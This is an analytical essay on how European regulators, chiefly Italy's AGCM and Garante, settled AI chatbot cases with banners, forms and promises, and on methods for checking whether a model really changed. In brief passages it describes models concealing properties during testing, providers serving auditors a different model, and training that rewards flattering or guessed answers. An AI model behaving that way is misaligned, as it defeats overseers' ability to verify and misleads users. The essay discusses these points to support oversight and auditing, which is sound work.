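# When regulators accept procedural fixes for technical AI harms they cannot verify

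## What a procedural fix is and what it leaves unchanged

On 16 December Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM (2025), closed its investigation of the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek without finding a breach of the law. DeepSeek had agreed, among other measures, to show Italian users a permanent banner asking them to check the chatbot's answers, which may be inaccurate.

In such a ruling, which lawyers call a commitment decision, the regulator closes the case on the basis of the company's promises, without finding that the company broke the law. The complaint concerned hallucinations, false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. Users who read the banner learn that the answers may be wrong, but the banner does not make hallucinations less common.

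Regulators have closed many AI cases, or let a suspended service return, after the company added a notice, an objection form, an age prompt, a written risk assessment or a promise to do better. Some of these remedies match the legal duty at issue exactly, and some have led to real changes. But people usually complain about what a system produces, which the remedy often doesn't change. Regulators are still opening cases. In November 2026, according to Radiocor's *Antitrust*, the AGCM opened one against Use AI, a subscription service that gives access to several companies' chatbots, partly over what it tells customers about hallucinations.

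Three kinds of regulator handle most of these cases. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law, which in the EU means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can order a company to stop processing people's data, which effectively forces a chatbot to leave the country. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT in 2023 and then set the terms for its return.

Consumer authorities such as the AGCM act against unfair or misleading commercial practices. The AGCM can make a company's promises binding and fine a company that breaks them between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated breaches it can suspend the business for up to thirty days. It can also reopen the case if the company gave it incomplete or misleading information.

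Online safety regulators enforce the duties of platforms, in the EU under the Digital Services Act, and often start by asking questions. In early December 2026, the EU asked large technology companies for information on sexual deepfakes, according to Eunews' *UE, scure su deepfake sessuali e richieste alle Big Tech* (2026). The division of powers between regulators is not settled. AGCOM, the communications regulator that coordinates enforcement of the Digital Services Act in Italy, told the AGCM that the DeepSeek case fell under AGCOM's powers, and the AGCM disagreed.

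### The layers of an AI service

A chatbot has several parts, and a remedy can change one without changing the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

A model is built from training data, a huge number of examples that developers collect from across the internet and clean. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs come closer to the examples. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using selected examples or rewards for good answers. A company cannot look up a false sentence about a person and delete it, as it could in a database, because no single place in the weights holds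 that sentence.

The other layers are easier to change. System instructions are text that the company puts in front of every conversation, for example to set the tone or rule out a topic. An output filter is separate software that blocks or replaces a model's answer before the user sees it. The interface is everything the user sees and clicks on, including the sign-up page. The last layer is the company's paperwork, which is not part of the running service and includes privacy notices, terms of use, risk assessments and reports to regulators.

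| Layer | Remedies that touch it | When answers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Objection forms, stricter filtering of data | After the next training run |
| Model weights | Further training against false answers | When the company releases the updated model |
| System instructions | An instruction to avoid a topic | At once |
| Output filter | A block on a name or a kind of content | At once, in products that run the filter |
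| Interface | Warning banner, age prompt, link to the terms | Never by itself |
| Company paperwork | Privacy notice, risk assessment, written promise | Only if the company acts on it |

One order can require several kinds of change. The conditions for ChatGPT's return in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April 2023, included an information notice that people could read before signing up, a declaration by new users that they were adults, and a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web. OpenAI also had to change a document so that it cited consent or legitimate interest, instead of the performance of a contract, as the legal ground for training on users' data.

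Two conditions went further. One gave people a right to object to the use of their data, which bears on training. The other required OpenAI to offer a tool for correcting false statements that ChatGPT generated about a person, or for erasing the data if correction was technically impossible. Only this tool was aimed directly at what ChatGPT wrote, and the Garante allowed for the possibility that correction would not work.

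A procedural fix changes documents, notices, forms or sign-up steps but not the model's outputs. A technical fix changes the outputs by altering the system's training, instructions or filters. Verification is evidence about the system's behaviour that the regulator obtains without relying on the company's word. Self-attestation is a company's own statement that it complies, which the regulator accepts as evidence.

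Procedural fixes are often easier to verify than technical ones. Anyone can check that a company has put up a banner by opening its website, but it is much harder to confirm a company's statement that it has retrained its model. A regulator may therefore end up with solid evidence for the procedural part of a settlement and only the company's word for the technical part.

### The two-copies test

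One way to classify most remedies is to imagine sending the same inputs to two copies of a service on the same day, identical except that only one has the remedy. If their outputs would differ, the remedy is at least partly technical. If not, it may still change who uses the service, how people use the answers, or what the company does next. A remedy that changes none of these things has no practical effect.

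Chatbots answer with some randomness, so one copy can give different answers to the same question. To compare a copy that has the remedy with one that doesn't, we therefore compare two probability distributions. P(y | x) is the probability that the copy without the remedy gives answer y to input x, and Q(y | x) is the same probability for the copy with it. The remedy changes the outputs if P and Q differ on the inputs that matter.

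Researchers have turned this comparison into a working procedure. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had in mind customers who reach a model through an API, a connection for software rather than for people, and who want to know whether the provider has quietly altered it. The tester sends the same prompts to both services and collects the answers. A function k then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word or word fragment. The test statistic is

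MMD = E[k(P, P)] + E[k(Q, Q)] − 2 E[k(P, Q)],

the average likeness of answers within each copy, less twice the average likeness across copies. If the copies are identical, answers from different copies resemble each other as much as answers from the same copy do, and the sum comes out near zero. The tester can then shuffle the answers between the two piles at random, many times over, to see how large the sum gets by chance.

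With the false-alarm rate set at 5% and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across several kinds of alteration was 77.4%. It detected additional training more than half the time after a single pass through a small set of examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

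The result on additional training suggests that a real change to a model's weights tends to show up well outside the subject it was aimed at, so outsiders such as regulators should be able to detect that a company has retrained its model. However, the test often missed a slight reduction in the numerical precision of the weights, so a finding of no difference does not prove that the copies are identical.

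A difference also doesn't show that the model has improved, because the statistic responds to a hidden watermark as readily as to better accuracy. A regulator concerned with a particular harm needs a score for that harm, and *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to use one. The tester scores answers from the baseline and current models for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and keeps adding prompts until the evidence of a shift passes a preset threshold. The tester can also decide beforehand how large a change must be to count.

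The practical obstacle is getting a copy of the system without the remedy. Once a company has updated its service, the old version is usually unavailable unless the company publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does. As a substitute, Gao and colleagues point to answers that the tester saved earlier from the same service. A regulator that collected a few hundred answers on the day it opened a case would have a baseline, whatever the company did afterwards.

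### Five hard examples

A warning banner seems to be an easy case, because the two copies give the same answers and differ only in a line of text beneath the chat box. But DeepSeek also promised to end its answers on medical, legal and financial questions with a sentence asking the reader to check them, which strictly speaking changes the outputs. It seems sensible to discount a fixed sentence of this kind, since the advice above it is the same. Any effect of the banner then has to come through the people who read it. The AGCM made this argument, writing that consumers would be able to make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service. A study of users could test that claim about their behaviour.

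An objection form fails the test on the day someone fills it in, because the weights already exist and both copies answer alike. The model still contains whatever it absorbed about the person, which can be a good deal. The EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, holds in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that queries may extract the data. The form affects later training, since a company that honours it will train its next model without that person's data.

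So the test needs to specify when it is run. A year later, it might give different answers for a model trained with the data and a model trained without it. For most people the difference would probably be too small to detect, since pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and other people's pages may mention the same person.

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the output. One of the names was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Mind Matters noted that another of the names, Guido Scorza, belongs to a board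 member of the Garante.

By the two-copies test this is a technical fix, because the outputs differ. They differ only in the consumer product, though. The same names caused no trouble through OpenAI's API or on its developer site, which suggests that the weights had not changed. The block also affected unrelated people. A teacher with a pupil of the same name could not have ChatGPT sort the class list, and one engineer showed that a blocked name, hidden in faint type in an image, would stop a stranger's session. Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* lists the "(in)adequacy of filters" among its concerns. A fix can be narrow, leaky and clumsy and still meet the definition of a technical fix.

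Whether a restricted mode for teenagers is a technical fix depends on what counts as the same input. If a service gives milder answers to accounts it treats as belonging to minors, a copy with the mode and a copy without it will answer such an account differently, so the mode is a technical fix. But if the service relies on a birth date that the user types in, a teenager who enters a false adult one gets the adult answers from both copies. The mode then reaches only the teenagers whom the sign-up step identifies as minors, and a regulator that tests the mode only with accounts correctly marked as children's would miss the weakness in sign-up.

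An age prompt that doesn't switch users to a different mode leaves every answer the same and works only by turning some people away. In 2023, the Garante first required OpenAI to have users declare their age, and gave it until the end of September to put a stronger age check in place.

The promise to invest in accuracy is the hardest of the five to classify. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), which sets out the company's commitments, describes work at three stages. Before training, DeepSeek filters out low-quality data. After training, it uses purpose-written question-and-answer pairs and a reward system that penalises hallucinations. In the finished service, web search gives priority to authoritative sources. All of these would count as technical fixes, and if DeepSeek did something new and substantial at any stage, the two copies would probably differ.

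But much of the text describes work already done. DeepSeek had built question pairs, tuned the reward system and added the search function before it signed, so these steps are present in both copies and cannot be effects of the remedy. The document sets no target rate of hallucination and no test for measuring it. DeepSeek was to report on its own compliance within 90 days. The promise was therefore procedural when the AGCM accepted it. It may have led to a technical fix since, but the settlement gave nobody outside the company a way to check.

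### Could not check, did not check, had no duty to check

When a regulator accepts a fix without verification, it may be in any of three situations, and they call for different criticisms.

Sometimes the regulator could not have checked because of a scientific limit, which is clearest for claims that a model lacks some hidden property. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The two-copies test would find no difference between them, however many prompts the tester sent. Seth and Sankarapu consider output tests sufficient to show that a model has a capability or to put bounds on its bias, but not to show that it has no concealed objective. Showing that would take evidence from inside the model, and the methods for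 getting it need access to weights and internal signals that outside testers working under current laws do not have. This is a position paper, and its ratings of particular laws are matters of judgement, but the point about identical records does not depend on those ratings.

Outsiders can usually check complaints about everyday chatbots. They can sample how often a chatbot gives false answers to legal questions, or test whether it produces a particular falsehood about a named person. The AGCM is a mild example of a regulator that could have checked and did not. On 10 December 2025, six days before its decision, it recorded DeepSeek's replies to everyday questions, including a request to explain Pythagoras' theorem, to gather evidence against AGCOM's view that the chatbot worked as a search engine. The decision reports no count of wrong answers.

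Data protection authorities also tend to rely on documents. The EDPB says they should review the documentation a company provides when judging its claim that its model is anonymous. That documentation may cover the model's resistance to attempts to extract personal data, though an authority with technical staff could also make such attempts itself.

A provider can evade outside checks by recognising a test and answering the tester with one model and the public with another. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Such evasion makes checking harder and more expensive, but not impossible.

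Often, though, the law did not require the regulator to check. The AGCM had accused DeepSeek of telling users too little about hallucinations, not of producing too many, and it wrote that the notices alone were enough to meet the complaint. On that reading, a banner is a fitting remedy and measuring accuracy would have been irrelevant.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification written specifically for general-purpose AI, and found only six of them in binding law. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and only two of those four apply to the model's developer, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. Across the whole sample, self-assessment was the most common form of evaluation. A regulator that accepts a company's own assessment may therefore be doing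 what its legislature provided for.

These situations can overlap. The AGCM could have sampled DeepSeek's answers but had no obligation to, so a critic who wanted sampling has as much reason to object to Italian consumer law as to the AGCM. Under that law, the fair test of the banner is whether people who see such a warning then check what they read.

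## Warnings that an AI system may be wrong

DeepSeek's banner was the first of three that the AGCM accepted in cases about hallucinations. The authority published the outcome in its weekly bulletin on 5 January 2026, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026). It then closed similar cases against Mistral, the French developer of the chatbot Le Chat, and Scaleup, a Turkish company whose app NOVA AI gives access to other companies' chatbots.

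### The three Italian cases

The AGCM opened all three cases under Articles 20, 21 and 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, which ban unfair commercial practices. A practice is unfair if it could lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the DeepSeek and NOVA AI opening notices, explains that the AGCM counts choosing one chatbot over a competitor as a commercial decision, even if the chatbot is free. By this reasoning, someone who doesn't know about hallucinations may choose the wrong chatbot and then make bad decisions about health, money or legal problems.

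All three cases ended in commitment decisions, under Article 27(7) of the same code.

When the case began, DeepSeek already showed a warning below the chat box, "Generated by AI, for reference only", and a similar one in answers to medical, legal and financial questions. The AGCM objected that the warning was vague and appeared in English even to people who wrote in Italian. DeepSeek agreed to replace both texts with Italian ones, to repeat the main warning on the sign-up page above the "Register" button, and to translate its terms of use. The AGCM noted that this would be the site's first national version.

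| | DeepSeek | Mistral | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the case | Short English warning below the chat box | Help-centre page and terms of service, not in Italian | No warning, according to the AGCM |
| New warning (translated) | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies." | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more." | "AI answers may not be accurate. Make sure to verify the information is correct." |
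| Warning inside answers | On medical, legal and financial questions: "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy." | None promised | None promised |
| Promise to reduce hallucinations | Yes, without a target | No | No |

Mistral argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy through a telecoms company, and that everybody knows AI systems can hallucinate. When the AGCM (2026) accepted the commitments on 17 February, Mistral had carried out all of them except translating its website, which it had four more months to do.

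In AGCM's *PS12973*, the published text of Scaleup's commitments, the company similarly argued that people who choose an app combining several chatbots know the technology better than the average user, and so already know about its errors. It denied any fault, but had put a warning on its website on 1 October 2025, two days after the AGCM's bulletin announced the case. Its terms also ban commercial, medical, legal and other critical uses, and put the risk of such uses on the user.

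Published accounts differ on DeepSeek's deadline. A summary by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, gives 90 days, while The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* gives 120. The AGCM's decision includes both. DeepSeek had 90 days from the acceptance of its commitments to carry them out, and 120 days from notification of the decision to tell the authority that it had done so.

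It is harder to tell what DeepSeek promised to do about hallucinations, because much of the promise describes work it had already done. In AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), the text that its lawyers submitted, DeepSeek claimed that its training methods had significantly reduced hallucinations but gave no figure. It also listed four kinds of hallucination it would work on (search, rewriting, legal and behavioural) without defining any of them.

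Neither the decision nor DeepSeek's text sets an error rate, a baseline or a follow-up test, so the threat of a fine does much more to keep the banner in place than to ensure accuracy. To show that DeepSeek had failed to reduce hallucinations, the AGCM would need to know how common they were in December 2025. *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), the AGCM's joint announcement of 30 April, reported that the companies had added the warnings. On hallucinations themselves, it mentioned only DeepSeek's agreement to invest in reducing them.

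### Why language models hallucinate

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it learned from its training data. No step in this process checks whether the finished sentence is true.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that such a model will invent some facts even if every sentence it learned from is correct. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from other facts. Birthdays are an example. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 150 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. An old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, uses such one-off items to judge how much a sample has missed:

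chance that the next item is new ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of items in the sample and N₁ is the number that occur exactly once. Here the chance is 150 in 1,000, or 15%.

A model whose probabilities match the patterns in its training text, which is roughly what Kalai and Vempala mean by "calibrated", will give about 15% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and far more are false, so nearly all the unseen birthdays it produces will be wrong. The model can only avoid this by imitating its training text less well, or by later learning to withhold answers.

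The analysis gives no such reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about systematic facts such as those of arithmetic. Developers therefore have more room to reduce invented references and wrong sums than to reduce invented birthdays.

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure earns a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

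The scoring could work differently. If a wrong answer cost t points, a model that is right with probability p would gain from answering only if

p − t(1 − p) > 0, that is, if p > t / (1 + t).

If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field should change how its main benchmarks are scored so that they stop penalizing uncertainty. They think this would help more than adding new hallucination tests.

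*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a way of rating how reliable people find a chatbot, gives two further explanations. First, developers use human ratings in later training, and raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training can favour pleasing answers over true ones. Second, Xu and colleagues proved mathematically in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input.

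DeepSeek told the AGCM that hallucinations are an unavoidable problem for the whole industry and that developers can only mitigate them. The research supports this, but that doesn't excuse a high error rate. A proof that some input will always produce an error doesn't show whether errors are common or very rare. Developers can also make errors rarer by getting the model to decline questions it is unsure about, and there is evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right.

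A banner doesn't affect any of these causes, because the company's software displays it on the page and the model does not receive it as input.

### How a warning could still help

A warning can reduce harm only if users catch more of the errors. Suppose that people ask n questions, that the chatbot gets a share h of them wrong, and that users catch a share c of the wrong answers. Then the number of wrong answers that people go on to use is

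n × h × (1 − c).

Better training lowers h. A banner can only raise c.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with false answers from AI, distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often treat as the same thing. Skepticism is realising that an answer may be wrong. Verification is checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision, which people may do even when they doubt it.

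Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000. Half of the users who get a wrong answer doubt it, half of those look it up, and four in five of those find the error. Users then catch 20 of the wrong answers and use the other 80. If a warning made every user doubt every answer and the other steps stayed the same, users would catch 40 wrong answers and use 60. Halving the error rate without any warning would leave them using 40.

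This calculation leaves out people who drop a doubtful answer without checking it. It also leaves out the downside of doubting correct answers, which are nine out of ten in this example. But it does show that a warning about possible errors mostly affects the first step, doubt, and that doubt helps little if few people go on to check.

Another weakness of a permanent banner is that people get used to it, though the AGCM counted permanence as a strength. It judged the new banner effective because of its wording, language, colour, type size and link to the terms of use, and it thought the word "always" made the invitation to check more forceful. These are reasons to expect people to notice and understand the warning, but not evidence that they will check the answers. The decision mentions no test with users.

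### Experiments on general warnings

Researchers have tested warnings like these, although not the Italian ones. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in which people used AI for a task such as choosing a car, answering a quiz or making a diagnosis. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Most of the research therefore shows whether people followed the AI, but researchers have to guess whether they doubted or checked its answers first.

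The closest match to the Italian banners is an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnosis. Students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its advice as much as those who saw no warning. Spearing and colleagues tested countermeasures to AI-generated misinformation, including a general disclaimer. Measures that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims they read.

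Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Their review is the best available summary, but it rests on a small number of experiments in artificial settings. They also found little research on real customers using a company's own chatbot.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a smaller study, varied where the warning appeared. Its 52 participants read short paragraphs of advice on finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, giving 378 sets of ratings.

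Average influence was 3.12 with no disclaimer, 3.23 with small type, 3.26 with the top banner and 3.40 with bold type. The differences were not statistically significant. The largest gap, between bold type and no disclaimer, was about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a study of this size could easily miss a real effect that small.

A more basic problem is that people reported moderate influence (3.12) even when there was no disclaimer, so the question was clearly measuring something else as well. Todkar also concludes that disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust in the AI paragraphs, because average trust stayed above the middle of the scale. But that average doesn't show what trust would have been without the disclaimers.

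One of Todkar's participants wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence in it. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. A modest-sounding chatbot could plausibly earn trust, which would be a problem for regulators if the effect were common, but one comment can't show how common it is. There is also reason to be careful with what people report about themselves. In an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people shopping for cars with an AI search tool were more satisfied than those using ordinary search, even when they made less accurate decisions.

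Other kinds of notice worked better. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Sources make answers easier to check. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Cabrera and colleagues told users where a particular AI system tended to fail. In three subject areas, this helped users catch errors and rely on the system when it was right.

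DeepSeek's extra warning on medical, legal and financial questions partly addresses this, because it appears where a mistake would do the most harm. But it has the same content as the general banner and gives users no information about how often, or in what way, DeepSeek gets legal questions wrong. It is also unknown whether people check more carefully when the subject is sensitive, because no study in the review compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one in the same experiment.

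Better notices will not solve the whole problem either. Bean and colleagues gave members of the public ten medical scenarios and a language model to help them. Participants identified the condition and chose what to do about it less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual sources. So people can get poor results from a good chatbot, and accuracy measured on the model alone will overstate what its users get.

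### Whether a notice meets a duty to inform

The AGCM has a good answer to most of this criticism. It accused the companies only of telling users too little, and they now tell them more. Italian users used to see a few vague words in English and now see a clear sentence in Italian. The privacy notice that the Garante required of OpenAI in 2023 also gave users more information. Consumer law treats adults as able to decide for themselves once they have the facts.

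If the duty is only to make the information available, the banners meet it despite the experimental results. But the AGCM's stated aim, an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service, requires more. The banners probably help people decide whether to use it. To decide when and how, people need to know which answers to check, and a sentence that appears beneath every answer doesn't identify which ones. The experiments suggest that most people won't work this out for themselves.

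The AGCM's reasoning also supports asking for more than a banner. In its opening notices, it argued that people need to know about hallucinations to choose between competing chatbots. The three new warnings are almost the same, so they don't help users tell which chatbot makes the most mistakes. A published error rate for each chatbot would help, if someone other than the company had measured it. Asking for these rates would have been within a duty to inform, and it would have given companies a reason to lower them.

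Mistral and Scaleup objected instead that users already know AI systems can be wrong. If so, the banners tell people nothing new and can hardly change what they do; if not, the companies had left out something important. The AGCM closed the cases without a finding, so it never had to decide whether the objection was true, and the next company can make the same argument. That company may be Use AI, which offers much the same service as NOVA AI and whose case must end within 270 days, according to Radiocor.

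Courts have taken a stricter view when someone lost out by relying on a false answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a passenger got misleading information from the airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal still held the airline responsible. A company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to reduce them, whereas the Italian banners leave the checking to users.

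## Forms for objecting to training and correcting false statements

Data protection law is stricter about false statements than the consumer law behind the Italian banners. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. People can also object to some uses of their data. AI companies usually handle both kinds of request through an online form, so the form's value depends on what the company does with each request. The best-documented example is Italy's action against ChatGPT, which ran from March 2023 to March 2026.

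### ChatGPT's month offline in Italy

The case began with a software bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy.

The Garante opened an investigation after reading press reports and soon widened it beyond the bug. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the service went offline there. The Garante gave four reasons: OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data, it had no legal ground for training its models on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing kept out children under 13, the minimum age in OpenAI's own terms.

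OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and offered to cooperate. Six days later the Garante set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April before the service could return. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required one tool for users to object to training on their own conversations, and another for anyone whose data OpenAI had obtained from third parties, even if they had never used ChatGPT. The tool for false statements had to let people "request and obtain" a correction, not just request one.

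OpenAI replied on 28 April, and ChatGPT returned the same day. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined the company, lists OpenAI's additions: a notice about training, a form for people in Europe to object or ask for erasure, an opt-out form for users' conversations, links to the privacy policy at login and sign-up, and an age prompt.

OpenAI had much less to offer on correction. It told the Garante that it was still researching the problem and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through the same form. When ChatGPT came back, people could therefore request a correction, but there was no established way to get one made.

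Some of the other measures already existed. According to OpenAI, users had been able to opt out through its support staff since the launch in November 2022, and through an online form since February 2023. At a hearing in April 2024, the company confirmed that people who didn't use ChatGPT had no way to object until the Garante intervened. Giving them one was a real gain, because OpenAI said more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Many of the people who appear in those pages have never had an account.

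The Garante had reasons to accept these terms. The block was an emergency measure, and the Garante announced on 12 April that the urgency would end once OpenAI met the conditions, while the investigation continued. The law also calls for an objection form. OpenAI chose "legitimate interest" as its legal ground for training, which lets a company use data without consent if its interest outweighs the effect on people. The GDPR gives people a right to object when a company relies on this ground, so the company must offer an easy way to do so.

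But people can only object if they know about the form, and those with no reason to visit OpenAI's website had the most to gain from a publicity campaign. The ninth condition required such a campaign, and OpenAI had to agree its content with the Garante. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page without the regulator's agreement. The Garante objected strongly, and in June it judged that OpenAI's further plans were unlikely to reach enough people.

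### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described this as the first generative AI fine under the GDPR. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month information campaign.

The largest part of the fine, €9 million, was for three linked breaches: failing to choose a legal ground before launch, informing people badly and not checking ages. Another €5.68 million was for the failed campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the bug to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish regulator instead.

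None of the Garante's fine against OpenAI was for false statements. The Garante wrote that this problem was far from resolved and that the breach was continuing, but it passed the issue to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) because OpenAI by then had an Irish subsidiary. It also left the DPC to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid ground for training, so the objection form rests on a legal basis that the Garante never approved.

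The fine was overturned because responsibility for OpenAI was split between the two countries. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with that country's regulator. The DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante sent its formal charges and nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date.

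A judge in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the lead regulator when a company sets up in the EU, unless a regulator has already taken a final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only ongoing breaches, because the EDPB wrote that the issue arose "mainly" with these. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". Moreover, the Garante's reading would require a court to examine the breach before it could decide which regulator was entitled to rule on it.

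The court decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. It did not consider whether OpenAI had informed people properly or had a legal ground for training, so the judgment neither confirms the Garante's findings nor clears the company. The court canceled both the fine and the second campaign.

In its June analysis, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up the alleged breaches. The firm mentions no appeal and describes the Italian chapter as closed "for now". Garante Privacy has removed the decision from its website, and a notice there says the removal is temporary.

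Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has given little sign of what it will do. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries for that year, into a children's hospital, TikTok and the use of X users' data for AI training. None concerns OpenAI. The DPC was wary of the Italian approach from early on. Helen Dixon, then its head, warned against rushing into chatbot bans that "really aren't going to stand up" (Irish Examiner, *Data regulator warns against rushing into chatbot bans*). The changes that followed the Italian ban stayed in place, although the fine did not stand.

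Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary written the day after the judgment, draws a similar lesson. The fine was the only final decision a European regulator had made on ChatGPT's launch, and its defeat in court may make other regulators more cautious, but the block had forced changes within weeks. The commentary somewhat overstates those changes by counting the training opt-out as new, when users already had one.

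### Which harms the remedies could reach

| Problem the Garante raised in March 2023 | Remedy in place when ChatGPT returned | What the remedy could reach |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know that OpenAI trained on their data | Notice on the website and at sign-up | Users who read it, and few other people |
| No legal ground for training | Legitimate interest as the stated ground, with objection forms | Later training runs, for people who object |
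| False statements about people | Email address and form, research into correction | Statements that somebody notices and reports |
| Children could use the service | Age prompt | Children who give their real age |

The remedy for false statements relies on the people they concern to notice them, which is hard because ChatGPT makes the statements in private conversations with others. People can ask ChatGPT about themselves, but its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

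Suppose that 2% of its answers about someone contain a false accusation, and that this person checks by asking ten times. The chance of seeing the accusation at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If ChatGPT makes a false statement about a person in 2% of its answers, about twenty of every thousand strangers who ask the same question will read it, while that person may never see it. The figures are hypothetical, but the imbalance arises whenever an error is rare and many people ask. A correction form works better for errors that ChatGPT repeats consistently, and for well-known people, who may hear about errors from acquaintances or journalists.

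In its other defence, OpenAI pointed to a pop-up that had warned users from the start that ChatGPT might be inaccurate. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that such warnings are useful but do not release a company from the duty of accuracy. A notice like DeepSeek's, which was enough for the AGCM under consumer law, would therefore not be enough under the GDPR.

### What happens after someone sends a form

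OpenAI explained its procedure to the Garante in a November 2023 letter and at the April 2024 hearing. If OpenAI grants an erasure request, ChatGPT stops giving out the data, and the company filters it out of future training. If someone asks for a correction, OpenAI first tries to fix the error by training the model further. If that fails, it blocks the person's information from ChatGPT's answers. A dedicated team reviews the requests and weighs them against other rights, such as the public's interest in information.

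None of these steps deletes anything from the weights of the current model. OpenAI told the Garante that its model is not a database and that personal data become "dematerialised" when the company prepares text for training. The first claim is right, but the second can't be true in general, or ChatGPT wouldn't need filters to stop it from giving out those data.

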